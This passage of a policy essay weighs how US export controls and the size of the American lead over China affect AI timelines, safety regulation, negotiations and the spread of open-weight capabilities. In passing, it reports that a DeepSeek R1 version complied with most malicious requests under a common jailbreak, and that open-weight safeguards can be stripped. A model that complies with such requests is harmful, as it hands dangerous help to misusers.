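American policy matters at least as much to forecasts for 2030 as Chinese chipmaking does. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, argues that enforcement of the export controls could decide whether the American lead shrinks almost to zero by 2030 or stays strong beyond 2035. The first outcome resembles Rhodium's loosest case, in which Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers and Chinese chipmaking also succeeds. Chinese factories alone are very unlikely to eliminate the lead by 2030, since even an optimistic forecast has Huawei producing less than a fifth as much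 compute as Nvidia.

By 2035 a Chinese developer might get there first, so Chinese chip surprises could affect the first arrival as well as the second. AI Futures Project conceded in the same essay that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. It thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if controls stayed weak, or in the late 2030s if the United States enforced them well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. But if Chinese immersion lithography machines aren't in large-scale use until around the mid-2030s, China may still have less compute than the United States in 2035.

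Two forecasters can therefore reasonably react differently to the same chip news. One who is confident that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 can almost ignore it. If the other gives a 60 per cent chance to 2027, 25 per cent to 2030 and 15 per cent to 2035, about half of the expected effect of the compounding error would come from the possibility of arrival in 2035.

After a long, successful slowdown, superintelligence would arrive when China is likely to be stronger. A deal that delayed it to 2040 would give Chinese chipmakers 14 years to catch up, so the United States would need to trust the agreement to last rather than rely on its lead.

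### Would a larger lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that a larger American lead would reduce the risks from AI. If Chinese developers are close behind, it says, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. If the American lead were 12 to 24 months, China would not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies time to set rules and more influence over AI safety in China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, which is a reason to treat its argument with caution.

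Anthropic supports its case with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry that a Chinese developer would be careless if it took the lead, but they don't show that American developers would be more careful if they were further ahead.

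Competition among American companies is the main obstacle to using a national lead over China for safety. The leading company has recently been no more than about two months ahead of its American rivals. Even if the United States led China by 24 months, that company could lose its position within two months if it paused alone. Using the national lead for safety would therefore require a government rule or an agreement among the companies.

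American officials have shown little interest in using it that way. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President JD Vance has warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Some companies encourage this attitude. Transformer reports that, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". The United States was already ahead when they argued for speed, so a larger lead might not change their minds.

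Ordinary safety rules, however, would shorten the lead very little. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current and likely future proposals, such as testing for dangerous abilities and third-party audits, would add 1 to 2 per cent to training costs, reducing a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. By the lag formula, that would shorten the lead by about three days. A fall in the advantage from tenfold to twofold, which Astral Codex Ten says could follow from large chip exports, would eventually shorten it by five to eight months. The estimate of the rules' cost relies partly on informal conversations with people at AI companies, but even if the rules added 10 per cent, the lead would shrink by only about two weeks. Fear of China is therefore a poor argument against modest safety rules, but a more serious one against a long pause.

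Critics of Anthropic's paper object that treating AI as a contest makes the contest more dangerous. Anthropic published it on 14 May 2026, during Trump's state visit to Beijing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with encouraging a more pragmatic approach to AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) says Anthropic should have called for dialogue instead of tougher measures. The Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an obvious interest in weaker controls. ChinAI, an American newsletter, has no such interest, but its *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* also criticizes the company for unfounded confidence and for ignoring contrary evidence.

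China may not be racing towards the same goal as the United States. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than build AI that can match people at everything. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that widespread use matters more than a small lead in model quality, and that it requires public trust. They cite a survey in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. On this view, testing and regulation would help America compete by building trust. The argument is strong for factories and hospitals, but weaker if AI soon automates its own research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

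The value of a longer lead depends on how much it changes the odds that American developers use it for safety. If there is a 40 per cent chance that they would use a seven-month lead this way, the expected gain is 2.8 months of caution. An 18-month lead gives more only if the chance stays above about 16 per cent. Anthropic expects the chance to rise as competitive pressure eases, while its critics expect it to fall because tighter controls would increase hostility and make cooperation harder. Nobody has good evidence on how large either effect would be.

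The same disagreement affects negotiations. Anthropic says a large American advantage improves the prospects for talks with China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Beijing would see a deal that preserved such an advantage as containment. Washington would be most likely to reject the terms that would attract China, including access to algorithms and time to catch up. This objection is serious for a comprehensive deal like the one in *AI 2040* but less so for small first steps. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, work the two governments could start without settling who leads.

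On the present evidence, tighter controls probably give the United States more time, but they don't ensure that it uses that time well. AI Futures Project recommends strict enforcement to those who want to win the competition, but it worries most about misalignment and would prefer both countries to stop racing. Those positions are compatible if controls gain time for safety rules and negotiations. If the government used the whole lead to develop AI faster, a forecaster should assume the lead did little to reduce misalignment risk, even if it reduced the risk from Chinese military or police use of AI.

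### When everyone else gets the capability

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. A dangerous capability could therefore reach criminals and small states soon after it first appears, even if the United States keeps its lead over China.

Defenders can repair their software during the delay before Chinese developers match a US model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for this reason. It reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which is probably close to Mythos Preview in general ability, became available to download almost seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. Defenders may have longer than that, because Chinese models have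 been further behind in hacking than in general ability.

A shortage of chips does little to stop this kind of spread. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and would fit in the memory of fewer than 20 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Export controls can delay the first Chinese model with a dangerous capability, but they can hardly keep a criminal group from running it after its release.

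The date of general access also depends on what developers choose to publish. If Chinese developers had kept their best models closed, the public would have had to rely on Amazon's Ergo in early December and would have been about 12 weeks further behind. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already seem to be moving toward closed models. But if a Chinese developer took the lead and still published its best models, defenders would have no delay in which to prepare. A forecaster of misuse should therefore estimate separately when Chinese developers will reach a capability and whether they will release it. Better Chinese chips could help those developers reach a capability sooner without making the model available to anyone else.
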